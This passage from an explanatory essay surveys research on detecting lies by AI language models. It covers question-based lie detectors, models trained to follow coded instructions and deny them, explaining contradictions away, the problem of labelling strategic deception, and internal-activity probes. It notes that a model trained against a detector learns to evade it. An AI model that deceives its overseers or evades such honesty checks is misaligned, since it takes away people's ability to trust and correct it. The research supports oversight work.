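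The detector picks up a disposition to lie, not the falsehood of a particular statement. When the researchers replaced a lie with a true answer, the detector still flagged lying, because the model was still under instructions to lie. When they put a false answer into an honest conversation, it usually didn't. In another test, they added one of two instructions to stop lying, which a person would think equivalent. The detector predicted further lies 76% of the time after one and 17% after the other. The actual rates were 28% and 1%, so it ranked the two instructions correctly but greatly overestimated both rates.

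The proof about compatible false accounts doesn't rule out such a detector, because the proof covers only sound checks. This detector isn't sound, since an honest model could also give an odd answer to a nonsense question. The checker relies on knowledge of how other liars behaved instead of knowledge about the subject.

That knowledge may not apply to a strategically deceptive model. One of the researchers said that a model trained against the detector would easily learn to pass it, and that they had unpublished experiments showing this. They hope that being able to ask any question would make evasion harder even for a sophisticated liar.

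Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, later tested a range of detection methods on five kinds of dishonest model. One kind puts the checker in a position close to the one discussed here. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to obey an instruction written in code and to deny that it knew of one. A checker who can't read the code sees an ordinary answer and a plausible denial. The linking fact is the decoded instruction, which the model has. Without it, the checker can't see that the answer obeys the instruction and that the denial is false.

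The simplest method, showing a model its own conversation and asking whether it contained falsehoods, achieved an average AUROC of 0.82 across the five kinds. Extra training on honest confessions, in conversations unrelated to the test, raised this to 0.88. Combining such training with a prompt that called for honesty also got the model to answer honestly about its coded instruction in roughly 80% of cases. So a developer who can retrain a copy of a lying model may be able to get the linking fact from the copy. However, Wang and colleagues point out that their models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies in other contexts. The tests therefore left out much of the work of keeping up a false account.

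### Explaining a contradiction away

A liar whose answers conflict can try to reconcile them by adding a fact, as honest people do. "Cassie hates coffee" and "Cassie buys coffee every day" can both be true if she buys it for her colleagues. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) measured how well 13 language models find such explanations. They used 195 pairs of statements that another model had judged contradictory. An explanation succeeded if it didn't contradict the first statement and, combined with it, made the second likely.

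Success rates ranged from 11% for the smallest model to 62.6% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Every model scored higher when it reasoned before answering, though the best one barely improved. Among those reasoned answers, doubling the output's length went with 44% lower odds of success, even after the researchers adjusted for how contradictory people had found each pair.

The judge also accepted somewhat too many explanations. Two of the researchers rated 104 explanations themselves and agreed on 79. The error rates they report for the judge imply that it accepted 21 of these 79. The researchers accepted 17, only 12 of which the judge also accepted.

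A liar's task is easier than this test in one respect, because the extra fact has to make the liar's two answers compatible but needn't make the second one likely. It is harder in other respects. The test used contentious pairs, which on average only about 62% of human annotators had called contradictions. Chan and colleagues also didn't check whether the explanations were true, whereas a liar's explanation has to fit everything else the model has said and everything the checker knows.

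Each explanation also gives the checker something new to investigate. If the forecaster defends its steel forecasts by mentioning an idle plant that could reopen, the checker can ask where the plant is and who owns it. An honest forecaster might give the same explanation and be right, so the explanation alone isn't a sign of dishonesty.

### Lies on request

In nearly all the experiments above, the models lied because somebody had instructed, trained or pressured them to. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such lies can't show whether a detector would work on strategic deception. Testing that requires examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, and Smith and colleagues think researchers lack such examples.

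It is hard to tell strategy from habit, as with the two models that misreported the laboratory's temperature. Researchers can look for evidence of strategy by changing what a model's audience believes and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained one model to give wrong answers to users named Alice. According to Smith and colleagues, that model is probably producing a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. The same may be true of the models that learned to give false answers about fruit.

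Role-play is another difficulty. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the president. It assured him that everything was safe, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. It may have treated the scene as fiction, with nobody to deceive.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini stuck to this so firmly that they consider it a real change of belief. If they are right, Gemini's false statements about its identity weren't lies.

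Follow-up questions don't solve these problems. Smith and colleagues accept that researchers can often find out what a model believes by asking it in several ways, but its answers may be unreliable if it is keeping up a lie. They think the most convincing evidence would be actions that contradict a model's statements, so they favour research on models that carry out tasks, such as writing software, over research on models that only talk.

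### Looking inside the model

Some detectors read a model's internal state while it answers. They don't need a linking fact, because they look for signs of lying instead of conflicts between outputs. The most common type is a probe, a simple classifier that learns from examples which patterns of internal activity are associated with lying.

Nyoma (2026) reports in *Rift* that a measure of internal activity perfectly separated lies from truthful answers in several models, even when the models were told to make their lies look natural. But the models were small (at most about 7 billion parameters) and mostly lied because a prompt told them to. Nyoma also warns that a probe in the study may have learned to recognise the role-play prompt instead of deception. In the broader comparison by Wang and colleagues, probes did worse than simply asking the model.

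A probe can detect new lies only if they have something in common internally with the lies it learned from. Smith and colleagues caution that they may not, just as a chess program can often play a certain kind of attack without any component devoted to it, because a general search produces each move. Even if a probe does work on strategic deception, nobody can show this without labelled examples, which are missing.

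### Measuring what a lie costs

Experimenters could measure $l$ and $h$, the rates of contradiction for lying and honest models, at different levels of ability. They could simulate an invented country's economy to generate hundreds of consistent facts about its plants, contracts and power supplies, none of which would be in any model's training data. A model would receive all the facts and an examiner only half. In some runs, the model would have to defend a false claim about one plant's capacity that the examiner's facts don't rule out. In others, it would defend a true claim that sounds just as unlikely. The examiner wouldn't know which kind of claim the model was defending, and would question several copies of it separately and keep their answers.

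The experimenters would then give the examiner the remaining facts in random order and record when the first contradiction appeared. A program could check the answers against one another and against the facts released so far, so that contradictions missed by a careless examiner wouldn't make lying look easier than it is.

If the ratio $l/h$ grew as models got stronger, Fluri and colleagues' prediction would be right. If it shrank towards 1, the counterargument would be right, and contradictions would become weaker evidence about honesty. The experimenters should also report $l$ by itself, because the ratio can rise while the checker catches fewer lies.

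The models in this test would lie on request, so it measures only whether a model can keep up a false account, not whether it would deceive anyone of its own accord. The test could show that false accounts are easy to maintain. But a strategically deceptive model might try harder than one following instructions, so failures in the test wouldn't show that the task is too hard for a deceptive model.
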